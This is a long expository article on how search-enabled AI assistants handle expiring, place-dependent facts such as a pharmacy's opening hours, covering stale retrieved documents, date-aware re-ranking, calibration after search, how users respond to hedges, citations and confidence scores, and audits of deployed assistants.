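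When search does change a model's behavior, it can lead the model to answer about the wrong thing. Xie and colleagues asked Llama 3.2 3B, "Who was playing when the shooting started?" Without search, it asked which shooting the user meant. After one search, it named a guitarist killed at a nightclub in Ohio in 2004. Similarly, an assistant that searches for "Mill Street pharmacy" before it knows the town may find a page for one town's pharmacy and report its hours without expressing doubt.

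Search results encourage models to answer unanswerable questions because web pages rarely mention what is missing from a question. Only 13% to 22% of the documents that models retrieved for unanswerable questions indicated a problem with answering. Six models abstained 89% to 99% of the time when all the documents indicated a problem, but only 16% to 20% when all of them seemed to support an answer. The questions in the two groups were different, so the documents may not explain the whole gap.

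The researchers also measured how many searches were unnecessary. For questions that a model handled correctly, they removed its searches one at a time, starting with the last, to see how few it needed. Six models averaged 0.62 searches per question when 0.36 would have been enough, an excess of 70.5%.

That figure is a poor guide to questions about opening hours. It counts a search as wasted if the model would have given the same answer without it, but a model can't check whether the pharmacy has changed its hours without searching. The researchers also left out questions that call for up-to-date information, and in most of their tests the models searched a stored copy of Wikipedia.

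Searches are also cheap, costing about one cent per question in Kale's tests. An assistant that knows which shop the user means, as in the earlier pharmacy example, should therefore search even if its memory is probably right.

When an assistant doesn't know which shop the user means, a search is useful only if the results can identify it. Changing the prompt can help models decline to answer. Telling six models that a question might be unanswerable raised their average abstention rate from 50.2% to 60.2% and lowered their accuracy on answerable questions from 71.4% to 69.9%. Adding worked examples raised abstention to 63.4%, with accuracy at 69.6%.

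One of those examples teaches the model to reply "I don't know" to "What is the weather like?" because the question gives no location. That is better than describing the weather in the wrong city, but an assistant that can talk to its user should ask "Where are you?" and then search.

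## When the retrieved source is itself out of date

Suppose the user replies "Norwich", and the assistant's search finds a page that lists the closing time of the pharmacy on Mill Street as 6. The hours on that page may be years old, even though the assistant has only just found it. A search can return a stored copy of a page, or a business directory that copied the hours from another directory in 2023. The pharmacy's own site may still show last winter's hours.

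A date on a page is of limited help because it usually records when someone wrote or edited the page. To know whether the opening hours listed there apply today, the assistant needs their validity boundary, the date or place beyond which a piece of evidence stops applying. A notice that reads "Winter hours, 1 November to 31 March" gives this boundary. If a page lists the hours under "Posted on 3 November", someone who reads it in May can't tell whether they have changed.

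Retrieval also tends to return old and new answers together. Yadav (2026), in *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory*, explains that a system that ranks passages by similarity can barely distinguish an old value of a fact from a new one. "Closes at 6" and "closes at 5:30" match the question "When does it close?" about equally well. Yadav reports that ordinary retrieval systems gave the outdated value 15% to 40% of the time when they had to answer. Yadav's company offers a rival product, so those rates need independent confirmation.

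### Old documents that overturn right answers

An outdated page can do harm even when the model would give the current answer without it. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) collects 317 cases in which official guidance had reversed: 87 in medicine, 100 in law, 60 in software and 70 in the rules of online platforms. In 2024, for example, the US Supreme Court ended a 40-year-old doctrine that courts should defer to federal agencies.

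The researchers first asked each model the questions without any document and kept the ones it got right. They then added a single outdated document and calculated

poisoning rate = right answers overturned by the document ÷ answers that were right without it

No attacker is involved, despite the name. The documents state guidance that was once correct.

The main comparison used medical questions and two small models from 2024. The researchers varied the label on the document and whether the prompt included an instruction to follow the document if it conflicted with what the model had learned in training.

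| Prompt | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral label, no instruction | 37% | 30% |
| "Most current" label, no instruction | 61% | 34% |
| Neutral label, told to follow the document | 75% | 66% |
| "Most current" label, told to follow the document | 76% | 66% |

With the neutral label, the instruction overturned 19 more answers in each model and rescued none. Developers often write such instructions to stop a model from inventing answers, but the instructions can make another kind of error more common.

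When Ahmed and colleagues supplied the current medical guidance instead, the models corrected 97% to 100% of their wrong answers and kept all of their right ones. The problem is that the models also followed outdated guidance.

When the prompt told the model to follow the document, the poisoning rate ranged from 17% to 91% across four fields and four models, including versions with 70 and 72 billion parameters. The rate was highest in medicine (66% to 91%) and lowest in software (17% to 35%). Larger models were not consistently more resistant.

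GPT-5.5, a much stronger model, lost 74 of its 83 correct medical answers when it was given a single outdated document. It lost 12 of 46 in law, 2 of 18 in software and 2 of 15 in platform policy, though these samples are small. The test probably used the researchers' standard prompt, which called the document "most current" and told the model to follow it. If so, the medical result partly measures how often GPT-5.5 follows a misleading prompt, and it could lose far fewer answers with a neutral one.

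Noticing that a document is old may not be enough either. In a separate test, Llama 3.1 8B labeled all 87 outdated medical recommendations as superseded. But when the prompt told it to follow those recommendations, it wrongly answered 35 of the 53 questions that it had answered correctly without them. Its labels were also poor evidence that it could recognize outdated recommendations, since it labeled 39 of the 87 current ones as superseded.

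None of these questions concerned shops, so applying the results to opening hours is an inference. The documents were also one-line recommendations with a year, whereas a real web page may contain other clues to its age. And a model seldom knows the current hours of a small pharmacy, so an outdated listing would rarely replace a correct answer. More likely, the model would repeat whatever listing it finds, which fits the experiments, where models rarely questioned a document that answered the question.

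### A date compared with a validity boundary

To test whether models take a document's age into account, Ahmed and colleagues ran a second experiment on 50 of the reversals. They gave each model the same old document, question and answer options in two prompts. One prompt dated the question before the guidance changed, when the old answer was right, and the other dated it after the change, when the old answer was wrong.

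A model that handles this well should switch answers after the change. The researchers measured how many percentage points the rate of old answers fell after the change, so a perfect model scores 100 and one that ignores the date scores zero. They also tested versions that stated, in a sentence or a small table, when the guidance stopped applying.

| Model | Dates only | Boundary in a sentence | Boundary in a table |
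|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 6 | 18 | 42 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4 | 30 | 28 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 12 | 100 | 100 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 14 | 94 | 100 |

The two large models switched correctly in only 6 and 7 of the 50 cases when given dates alone, but in 47 to 50 when given a stated boundary.

The low scores in the first column are at least partly due to missing information. A document from 2019 can't show that an agency changed its advice in 2023, so a model needs that information from elsewhere. When the boundary is stated, the model only has to compare two dates. In the large models, the components that used the boundary also helped with ordinary date comparisons and numerical thresholds, which suggests that these models handled all three as the same kind of task.

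This makes a stated end date far more useful to a developer than a publication date. A capable model that retrieves "Winter hours, valid until 31 March" in May can reject those hours without help. If a page gives no end date, the developer can use the age of the hours to estimate how likely they are to still be correct and give the model that estimate, though Ahmed and colleagues didn't test this.

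### Putting newer pages first

A simpler remedy is to favor recent documents before the model reads anything. Ahmed and colleagues tested a re-ranker, a program that reorders search results, with this rule:

score = 0.5 × similarity + 0.5 × recency + 0.1 if the document says that it replaces earlier guidance

Recency runs from 0 for the oldest year in the collection to 1 for the newest. If the collection covers 2022 to 2026, a 2022 directory with a similarity of 0.82 scores 0.41 and a 2026 page with a similarity of 0.78 scores 0.89, so the page ranks first even though the directory has the higher similarity.

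With accurate dates, the re-ranker lowered poisoning by 4.6 to 10.0 percentage points in tests on law and medicine with Qwen2.5 7B and GPT-4o. This helps, but poisoning rates were still between 53% and 61%. Without dates, the re-ranker's effect ranged from lowering poisoning by 4 points to raising it by about 1. With wrong dates, it never selected the current document in any of the four fields, which was worse than ignoring dates.

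This rule would work even less well for shop pages because it counts in years. A listing from January 2026 and one from November 2026 get the same recency score, although the shop may have changed its hours in between. A finer scale would fix that, but it wouldn't help with a redesigned site that still shows old hours. A re-ranker would need the date when someone last checked the hours, which many pages don't give.

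Yadav's system stores each fact as a subject, a relation and a value, such as "Mill Street pharmacy, Tuesday closing time, 6 p.m." When a newer statement contradicts the old value, the system retires the old value instead of ranking the two. Yadav reports that this nearly eliminated outdated answers. The method still depends on knowing which statement is newer. If the system reads an old directory today and treats its hours as current, it will replace the correct hours with outdated ones.

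### How often a search finds the current answer

On Kale's 288 questions about facts that had changed, all four models usually searched, but none got more than 72% right. Kale also gave the same models the titles and snippets of the top two Google results, which they summarized before answering.

| Model | Searched | Correct with its own search | Correct with Google results |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 87.5% | 68.4% | 87.8% |
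| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 91.0% | 60.8% | 85.3% |
| GPT-5 | 92.1% | 71.4% | 90.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 93.9% | 66.2% | 88.1% |

Missed searches explain only part of the shortfall. Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed to search on 6% of the questions but got 34% wrong. The last column shows that the current answers were fairly easy to find, so most of the remaining errors came from what the models searched for and which results they used. Some errors may also have come from the scoring, which accepted only answers that matched a listed form.

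Two annotators read a sample of the wrong answers that followed a search and recorded the earliest step that went wrong. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the error began with a bad query in 44% of cases, a bad source in 40% and a failure to use good evidence in 16%. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the shares were 39%, 48% and 13%. The figures for the OpenAI models are less reliable. GPT-5's shares add up to 107%, and GPT-5 mini had only about 55 wrong answers after a search, fewer than the planned sample of 75 per model.

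In one of Kale's examples, a model was asked who ran the Open Knowledge Foundation in 2016. It searched for "OKF CEO" without the year and named a later head. In another, a model that needed the president of Mozambique in 1996 relied on a New York Times article from 1975. The article was accurate when it was published, but the country had a different president by 1996.

All four models did worse on questions where they searched twice than on those where they searched once. GPT-5 had the smallest drop, from 81% to 69%. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the largest, from 67% to 13%, though it searched twice on only eight questions. Harder questions probably prompt more searches, so the drop doesn't show that a second search does harm, but it does suggest that an answer is less likely to be right after one. An assistant that searched twice could reasonably recommend a phone call.

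### Confidence after a search

A model that has just read a page may be more confident than the page justifies. Kale reports that search made all four models overconfident on the 783 questions about older facts, but the published numbers don't support this. GPT-5 got 90.7% of those questions right with search. Since confidence can't exceed 100%, it could have been overconfident by at most 9.3 percentage points on average. Its reported calibration error was 0.17, so some of that error must be underconfidence.

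GPT-5's reported Brier score of 0.29 also suggests that it was underconfident. It gave so few wrong answers that its score could be that high only if its average confidence was at least ten percentage points below its accuracy.

Kale's tables also conflict. GPT-5 searched on 655 of the questions, and without search it had answered 237 of those correctly. Even if it had answered all 128 others correctly, its accuracy without search would have been only 47%, but another table gives 75.5%. Claude Sonnet 4.6's results have the same problem. Until someone resolves these discrepancies, the study is weak evidence about confidence.

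*The Confidence Dichotomy* (Xuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence. It measures a model's average confidence when it is wrong, comparing a small model, Qwen2.5 3B, in three forms: without tools, with a tool and instructions to use it, and with extra training in using the tool. The comparison includes only questions that all three forms answered incorrectly, so differences in confidence can't come from each form getting different questions wrong.

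| Test | No tool | Tool and instructions | Tool and training |
|---|---|---|---|
| General questions, web search | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Multi-step questions, web search | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.97 |
| Competition mathematics, running code | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.87 |

Search made the model more confident in its wrong answers, while running code made it less confident. Xuan and colleagues suggest this is because code often fails with an error message, whereas a search nearly always returns something. The explanation fits outdated listings well, since a page with last year's hours looks just like one with this year's. But Xuan and colleagues tested only models with 3 to 7 billion parameters, and their search tool mostly used a stored copy of Wikipedia from 2018. Coding agents can be overconfident too, as *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) found for GPT-5.2 Codex, Gemini 3 Pro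 and Claude Opus 4.5.

Research on this goes back to BrowseComp, a 2025 test of web-browsing agents on questions that are hard to answer but easy to check. Its Chinese counterpart, *BrowseComp-ZH* (2025), found that DeepSeek-R1's calibration error rose from 59% to 65% with search, while its accuracy fell from 23.2% to 7.6%. OpenAI's Deep Research, which searches repeatedly, had a calibration error of only 9% on the same test, so searching did not inevitably lead to poor calibration, even among these early systems.

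Newer models still have large errors on such questions. *K-BrowseComp* (Lee, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 300 hard questions about Korea. GPT-5.5 got 45.7% right with a calibration error of 32%, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro got 30.0% right with an error of 18%. The study tested the models only with search and used questions whose answers don't change, so it shows how well models judge their answers after a difficult search, but not how well they judge an old source.

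Stated confidence can still help a developer choose which answers to check against a second source. In *BrowseConf* (2025), the best model was right only 53% of the time when it stated 90% to 94% confidence. But answers below 70% confidence were almost never right, and answers above 95% were right more than twice as often as average. However, the developer shouldn't show "92% sure" to a user who is about to drive to the pharmacy.

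### Sources that say when they apply

Ahmed and colleagues recommend that retrieval systems store effective dates, validity intervals and links from old guidance to its replacement. A structured listing can store the same kinds of information for a shop. The next table shows what a complete record for the pharmacy might contain.

| Field | Example | Mistake it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Regular hours | Tuesday, 9:00 to 17:30 | Guessing from similar shops |
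| Valid period | 1 November 2026 to 31 March 2027 | Using winter hours in May |
| Exceptions | 25 December, closed | Using ordinary hours on a holiday |
| Last confirmed | 2 December 2026, by the pharmacy | Treating old hours as new |
| Place | Mill Street, Norwich, with its time zone | Using another branch's hours |

The seven-day schedule in Google's listing data applies to particular dates and is useless once they have passed, whereas a list of regular hours has no end date.

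If a pharmacy's listing has no entry for 26 December, the pharmacy may be keeping its ordinary hours, or nobody may have entered the holiday hours yet. The assistant can't tell which unless the listing also lets the owner confirm that ordinary hours apply. Without that confirmation, it should treat the hours on a public holiday as uncertain, even if the rest of the listing is up to date.

To report stock accurately, an assistant needs a frequent feed from the shop's own sales system. Suppose an item's stock status lasts 12 hours on average. If the shop exports its stock at 3 a.m., the chance that the status is unchanged at 5 p.m. is exp(−14/12), or about 0.31. If it exports every 15 minutes, the chance is about 0.99. Both feeds might show today's date, so the assistant also needs the time of the export. A price feed can update less often, but it should include the end date of any sale price.

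If a shop has no feed, software could phone and ask. When 40 people want to know the pharmacy's hours on 26 December, one automated call could replace 40 two-minute calls to the staff. Each answer would need its own expiry date, since the answer to "Are you open now?" expires the same day, while holiday hours stay useful until the holiday. The answer can also be wrong if, for example, the software mishears "5:30" or reaches a new employee who is guessing. And if every assistant made its own calls, small shops might stop answering them.

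### When two listings disagree

Search results can disagree for reasons other than age. In *DRAGged into CONFLICTS*, Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) had experts sort the results of 458 searches into five groups: no conflict, answers that can all be right, contested opinions, outdated information and false information. When some sources are outdated, the researchers say the reply should put the newest information first and may include older figures. For example, a good reply about how many people have visited the International Space Station gives 279 as of March 2024 and identifies 258 as an older figure, rather than presenting 258 and "over 260" as rival claims.

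Models often hedged unnecessarily, even when one source was clearly newer. Telling them the correct type of conflict raised the share of suitable replies by an average of 24 percentage points. But they first have to identify the type themselves, which is harder. Khatri, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need an LLM to Know Why Sources Conflict?*, found that Gemini 3.8 Flash identified the correct type 70% of the time.

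Khatri and colleagues also removed the publication dates from the search results, which made no significant difference to any of the 11 specialized classifiers they tested or to Gemini 3.8 Flash. They think the models recognize outdated sources from words in the text such as "former" and "as of", which a shop listing that reads "Tue 9–6" doesn't have. Adding a recency rank to each result didn't help either, so for shop hours it may be safer to have ordinary software compare the dates.

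For example, suppose it is 5:45 p.m. on a Tuesday, and a directory says the pharmacy closes at 6 while a map listing says 5:30. Someone last confirmed the directory's hours 20 months ago and the map listing's hours 2 months ago. As in the earlier example, opening hours stay the same for two years on average, and each listing had a 95% chance of being right when someone confirmed it.

Considered alone, the directory has a 0.95 × exp(−20/24) ≈ 0.41 chance of being right now, and the map listing has a 0.95 × exp(−2/24) ≈ 0.87 chance. Those figures add up to more than 1, although at most one listing can be right, so the assistant has to take the disagreement into account. The listings would agree if both were right when confirmed and the hours stayed the same for the 18 months in between. This gives

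chance of disagreement ≈ 1 − 0.95 × 0.95 × exp(−18/24) ≈ 0.57

A mistake in the map listing would nearly always cause a disagreement, so the disagreement raises the chance of a mistake from 0.05 to 0.05 ÷ 0.57, or about 0.09. The chance that the pharmacy closes at 5:30 today is therefore 0.91 × exp(−2/24) ≈ 0.84. The old directory lowers this chance only slightly, because a change of hours is a much more likely explanation for the disagreement than a mistake in the listing.

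The result depends on what the map listing's date records. Suppose there is an even chance that it records only an edit to the page, and that if it does, someone last checked the hours three years ago, which would make the directory the newer source.

| | Both dates reliable | Map listing's date in doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Closes at 5:30 | 0.84 | 0.44 |
| Closes at 6 | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Neither | 0.12 | 0.35 |

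This example assumes an even chance that the pharmacy is open at 5:45 if neither listing is right. The overall chance that it is open is then about 0.10 with reliable dates and 0.38 with the doubtful one. If, as before, a wasted trip counts as a loss of 30 minutes and a missed errand as a loss of 60, a reliable answer would save about 6 minutes on average in the first case and 18.5 in the second. A phone call takes only 2 minutes, so the assistant should give the pharmacy's phone number in both cases. At 2 p.m. the disagreement would hardly matter, because the pharmacy is open then according to both listings.

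Counting listings is a poor substitute for this calculation. If three directories list 6, they may all have copied the same page, in which case their agreement adds almost no evidence. The assistant should count them as one source unless they have separate observation dates.

The assistant should also check that the listings describe the same thing. One may show a supermarket's hours and the other those of the pharmacy counter inside it, or only one may include today's special hours. Both can then be right, but the user needs today's hours for the pharmacy counter.

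## How to word the uncertainty and what users do with it

After choosing 6 as the most likely closing time, an assistant still has to tell the user how much to trust that answer. A useful signal has up to six parts: the answer, the date of the observation, the location the assistant assumed, the source, the reason the answer may be wrong, and the quickest way to check it.

The answer and the way to check it matter most, because the user can act on them directly. The date and the source let the user compare the answer with what they already know. Someone who saw a notice about new hours last month can discard a listing from February. Naming the place lets the user catch a mistake that the assistant can't detect, such as the wrong Mill Street. A reason for the uncertainty helps if it is specific, such as "Today is a bank holiday, so it may close early" rather than "hours may vary."

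When an assistant with a May training cutoff answers from memory, "my information is from May or earlier" is more accurate than "as of May", because its information may be much older than the cutoff. If a web page doesn't show when someone last confirmed a business's opening hours, the assistant should say that it doesn't know how old the information is.

Few replies need all six parts. If the pharmacy's own page gives hours for today's date, "Its website lists 9 to 6 today" is enough.

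### One reply written five ways

Suppose a user in Norwich asks at 5:15 on a Tuesday in December when the pharmacy on Mill Street closes. The assistant has found only a directory listing with hours last confirmed in February. As in the earlier example, there is about a 63% chance that those hours still apply.

| Style | Reply | What the user learns |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | "It closes at 6." | A closing time, with no sign that it is ten months old |
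| Blanket disclaimer | "It closes at 6. AI can make mistakes, so check important information." | Nothing about this answer in particular, since the same words could follow any reply |
| Verbal hedge | "I'm not sure, but I think it closes at 6." | That this answer is doubtful, but not why or what to do about it |
| Percentage | "It closes at 6 (63% confident)." | How doubtful the answer is, if the user reads the number as the chance that it is right |
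| Dated and sourced | "A directory lists a 6 p.m. Tuesday closing for the Mill Street pharmacy in Norwich, but its hours date from February and may have changed. To check, call 01632 960014." | All six parts |

Neither the verbal hedge nor the percentage shows whether the assistant has an old listing, two conflicting listings or the wrong town, and each problem has a different remedy. The last reply makes it clear that a phone call will settle the question, but it is several times longer than the others.

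### What people do with a hedge

The controlled experiments described here used medical questions, trivia, exam questions and the like. None was designed to test facts that expire or depend on place, and the wrong answers in them were not outdated ones. Applying the results to opening hours is therefore an inference.

In *I'm Not Sure, But…* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), 404 people answered eight yes-or-no medical questions. Most saw replies from a fictional AI search engine that was right on four of the eight. For one group, half of the replies began with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems". For another, half began with an impersonal hedge such as "There is uncertainty, but it seems". The researchers chose at random which replies to hedge, so a hedge did not indicate whether the answer was right.

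| What people saw | Agreed with the AI | Answered correctly | Answered correctly when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI replies, no hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% | 33.0% |
| First-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% | 47.8% |
| Impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% | 40.1% |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% | 64.7% |

First-person hedges made people more accurate, mostly because they accepted fewer wrong answers. Impersonal hedges had weaker overall effects that were not statistically significant. But even with first-person hedges, people did much worse on the questions the AI got wrong than people who had no AI. The first-person group was also less keen to use the system again (2.91 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.25 without hedges).

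These people could search the web, and they reported doing so 34% of the time after a hedged first-person reply, compared with 23% after an unhedged one. A hedge about a pharmacy may also prompt people to check, if checking is easy. But the effect may be smaller, because people care less about errors in everyday matters than in medical ones.

The exact wording matters a good deal. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that people relied on an answer 4% of the time when it began with "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% with "I'm pretty sure it's" and 68% with "I'm fairly sure it's". All the percentages in its list are multiples of four, which suggests only about 25 judgments per phrase. Small differences therefore mean little, but the gap between 4% and 52% is too large to dismiss. "I'm not sure" was also the most common expression of doubt from the chat models in that study. If an assistant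 adds "maybe" to an answer that has a 63% chance of being right, many users may treat it as no answer.

People are poor at judging an answer's reliability from an ordinary explanation. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people to estimate the chance that a model's answer was right. People who read the models' usual explanations scored 0.59 to 0.60 at telling right answers from wrong ones on the AUROC scale, where a coin flip gives 0.5. The models' internal confidence scored 0.75 to 0.78, so it contained information about reliability that the explanations didn't convey.

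The researchers then varied the wording from "I am not sure" to "I am sure", and the length of the explanation. People were more confident in an answer when the wording was more certain and when the explanation was longer, although longer explanations didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. So adding a paragraph about how pharmacies set their hours would probably make an outdated closing time more convincing.

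To estimate the effect of honest wording, Steyvers and colleagues kept only the ratings for which the strength of the words matched the model's internal confidence. In this subset, people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones, but their own answers to the multiple-choice questions were no more accurate. They could tell which answers to doubt but had only their own knowledge to replace them with. Similarly, a user who doubts a pharmacy's closing time needs a way to check it, such as the pharmacy's phone number.

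### Percentages and detailed scores

People interpret confidence percentages differently, even though a percentage looks more precise than "probably". Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight chatbot users for *When Should I Trust This?* Some took a confidence figure as the chance that the answer was right. Others took it as the share of the reply that was accurate, or as how closely the reply followed its source. One assumed that high confidence meant the system had already double-checked the answer. That assumption is dangerous when a listing is old, because the user would skip the one check that could show its details have changed.

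In the main experiment, 5,151 people each looked at a screenshot of one exchange, about caring for a snake plant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. Some saw a label for high or low confidence, and some saw "85%" or "30%". Across the formats, people rated high-confidence answers 3.77 out of 5 for accuracy and low-confidence ones 3.62, a small difference for such different signals. But they had no decision to make, so the experiment doesn't show whether "30%" would have led anyone to call someone to check the answer.

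After people learned whether the answer was right, their trust fell by an average of 0.57 points if they had seen a high-confidence signal and 0.41 points if they had seen a low-confidence one. Learning that the answer was wrong lowered trust far more, by an average of 1.42 points.

Detailed confidence scores can discourage people from checking answers. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people medical answers with no confidence information, one score for the whole answer, a score for each step of the argument, or highlighting on uncertain words. People who saw scores for each step clicked on links for 32% of questions, compared with 56% for people who saw no scores. They also searched the web less often (25% compared with 34%). Highlighting raised agreement with the AI from 67% to 73%, but none of the displays made people more accurate.

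The paper's second analysis gives different click rates for the same group, so the direction of the result is more reliable than its size. The researchers suggest that scores for each step may let people judge reliability without looking elsewhere. But accuracy did not improve, so it seems just as likely that the scores made people feel that someone had already checked the answer. For opening hours, this favors one plain sentence saying how old the listing is over separate scores for the day, the address and the closing time.

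### Sources help most when they can disagree with the answer

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) tested links and explanations with 308 people. The questions were about obscure facts, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. The table shows how often people gave the same answer as the AI.

| Reply contained | AI was right | AI was wrong |
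|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Answer and links | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Answer, explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Links made people agree with the AI more when it was right and less when it was wrong, whereas explanations made them agree more in both cases. But people clicked on a link in only 22% to 28% of cases, and even with links they accepted most of the wrong answers.

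The benefit may not extend to outdated answers. The links in the experiment led to real, relevant pages that were generally accurate, so a person who clicked could discover that the AI was wrong. If an assistant takes a pharmacy's closing time from an outdated directory and links to that directory, the person who clicks will see the same wrong time. A link to the pharmacy's own site is more useful, if the pharmacy keeps it up to date.

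Other studies suggest that people may also accept a link as a substitute for checking. In *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI*, Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues (2026) watched 20 people use the Copilot assistant in Microsoft's Edge browser. Citations made Copilot's answers seem more trustworthy, but participants didn't feel they needed to open the links. When participants did check facts, they often used the same sources as Copilot, which would not reveal an outdated listing. In *Trust Me on This*, Łajewska and Balog (2026) found that citing sources raised trust more than other kinds of explanation did, but only for factual or technical questions. Opening hours are factual, so a citation will probably make an answer about them more convincing whether or not the listing is current.

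One remedy is to put the evidence in the reply itself. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) tested citations that open a small window showing the steps behind a claim about data. With these citations, people judged correct claims as more accurate and incorrect claims as less accurate than with no explanation. Warren and colleagues' interviewees also preferred excerpts to bare links, because excerpts take less effort to check. When giving opening hours, an assistant could quote "Tue 9–6, updated February", so that people who wouldn't click a link still see the date.

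There is some evidence that giving a reason for the uncertainty also helps. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-supported fact-checking, some participants said they used the stated sources of uncertainty to decide when to trust the system less. The study also found that people who trusted the system more used the evidence less, so the users most likely to accept an old closing time may be the least likely to read about its age.

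### Matching the words to the model's confidence

A hedge is faithful if its strength matches the model's own uncertainty. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, measured this by comparing two numbers for each statement in a reply. Decisiveness is the probability that a reader would give the statement, judging only by its wording. Confidence comes from asking the model the same question 20 more times and taking the share of answers that don't contradict the statement. Then

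faithfulness = 1 − average of |decisiveness − confidence|

Suppose a model answers that a pharmacy closes at 6. Of its 20 further answers, 13 agree and seven give another time, so its confidence is 0.65. "It closes at 6" has a decisiveness of about 1, so it scores 0.65. "It probably closes at 6" scores 0.95 if readers take "probably" to mean 70%.

The researchers compared models by averaging their scores so that every level of confidence counted equally. Under this method, a model that always sounds certain scores 0.5. The leading models of early 2024 scored between 0.52 and 0.57 without special instructions. They answered decisively even when repeated attempts gave different answers.

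*MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test on 16 models and ten sets of questions. Average scores ranged from 0.36 to 0.54 by default, and from 0.50 to 0.62 with the best of several simple instructions to express doubt. Prompts that told a model to reflect on its confidence before answering and to express any doubt in the reply improved faithfulness by up to 61%. The models are now old, but the result suggests that developers can improve hedging considerably without retraining.

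The argument for faithful hedging is that withholding doubtful answers also discards many correct ones. In a simulation by Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, a model with an error rate of 25% had to discard 52% of its correct answers to reduce that rate to 5%. With a faithful hedge, the user still gets the answer and learns how confident the model is in it. On this view, "I am confident" means only that the model would probably give the same answer again. The researchers call confident wrong answers "honest mistakes", which only more knowledge can fix.

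An outdated closing time can be this kind of mistake. In the earlier example, a model was still 95% confident in opening hours that had only a 63% chance of being right. If its repeated answers are just as consistent, a flat "It closes at 6" gets a faithfulness score of 0.95. Wording that conveys 63% would serve the user better but scores only 0.68, because it expresses more doubt than the model's repeated answers show.

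Liu and colleagues found a similar conflict. Two methods designed to match confidence to accuracy lowered faithfulness scores from 0.51–0.62 to 0.10–0.29. A developer who lowers an assistant's confidence to account for the age of its information should therefore expect lower scores on a faithfulness test.

Dating the claim removes much of the conflict. The model can say "When my information was current, it closed at 6" as firmly as its confidence warrants, then add that the hours may have changed, with wording that depends on the age of the information. This would need testing with real users, since some may hear "it closed at 6" and ignore the tense.

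### Whether frequent caveats stop working

Two separate arguments support the common view that users learn to ignore frequent caveats. One is about information and doesn't depend on psychology. Suppose an assistant gives 100 answers, 20 of them wrong, and the user has time to check 30. If every answer carries the same caveat, the user has to pick at random and will catch six errors on average. If only 30 answers carry caveats, and 15 of those are wrong, the user can check all 30 and catch 15, so the uniform caveat is worse even for a user who reads it every time.

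The other argument is that people stop noticing a signal they see constantly, which psychologists call habituation. This is plausible, but the experiments here can't establish it because they showed people hedges in only a single session. Villavicencio and colleagues point out that people often accept wrong answers despite the standard warnings on chatbots. That fits habituation, but it would also happen if the warnings had never worked.

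In a 2024 experiment by Kim and colleagues, which used eight questions, seeing first-person hedges may have made people more careful in general. When the AI was wrong and did *not* hedge, people who saw such hedges on half of the replies answered correctly 43.6% of the time, compared with 33.0% for people who never saw a hedge. This is only a hint, because the two figures come from different statistical models and impersonal hedges had no such effect (32.8%).

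Research on other repeated warnings, such as browser security alerts, would be at best a loose guide to how users treat these caveats. People who dismiss a browser alert may never find out whether it was justified, but someone who relies on outdated opening hours finds out on reaching a locked pharmacy. Users could therefore learn from experience how often a caveat is right, and heed or ignore it accordingly. To test this, a developer could show one group a caveat on every local answer and another group a caveat only on answers from old listings, then, after a month, compare how often each group checks answers that are outdated.

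Until someone runs that test, the argument about information is reason enough to avoid uniform caveats. Dates are less prone to either problem, because "confirmed yesterday" and "confirmed in February" tell the user different things even if every reply includes a date.

### Spoken replies

A voice assistant can't rely on links, and its user can't skim a long caveat or reread it. The experiments on hedges and links all used text on a screen, so advice about spoken answers is again an inference.

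The dated and sourced reply from the table takes about 15 seconds to say aloud, and much of that time goes to a phone number that a driver can't write down. A shorter version is "In February, the Mill Street pharmacy in Norwich closed at 6 on Tuesdays. Shall I call them?" The date comes first, so a user who interrupts after hearing the closing time already knows how old the information is. The reply names the town because there is no map to show the user that the assistant has picked the wrong one. The offer to call replaces both the link and the phone number.

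If the assistant can't place calls, it can send the phone number to the user's phone. It can wait to name the directory until the user asks a follow-up question such as "How do you know?" A percentage works poorly in speech because the user would have to remember it along with the time and then work out what to do. "Call before you go" takes no longer to say and tells them directly.

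## Errors about businesses, prices and public services in deployed assistants

Several groups have checked assistants' answers about real shops, fares and voting rules against the facts. These audits give error rates for particular products at particular times. News reports and legal cases can't establish error rates, but they show who is harmed by a mistake and how hard it can be to correct.

### Claims about local businesses

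In August 2026, the research firm Empirank published an audit of local recommendations by an OpenAI model with web search. Empirank specializes in answer engine optimization, which aims to get businesses mentioned favorably in AI answers, so it benefits if businesses worry about errors. According to PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site, the audit started with 3,000 businesses and kept the 182 that the model recommended and that Empirank could confidently identify. Empirank then compared the model's 1,257 testable claims about these businesses with the available evidence.

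| Result | Claims | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence confirmed the claim | 749 | 59.6% |
| Evidence contradicted the claim | 24 | 1.9% |
| Evidence did neither | 479 | 38.1% |
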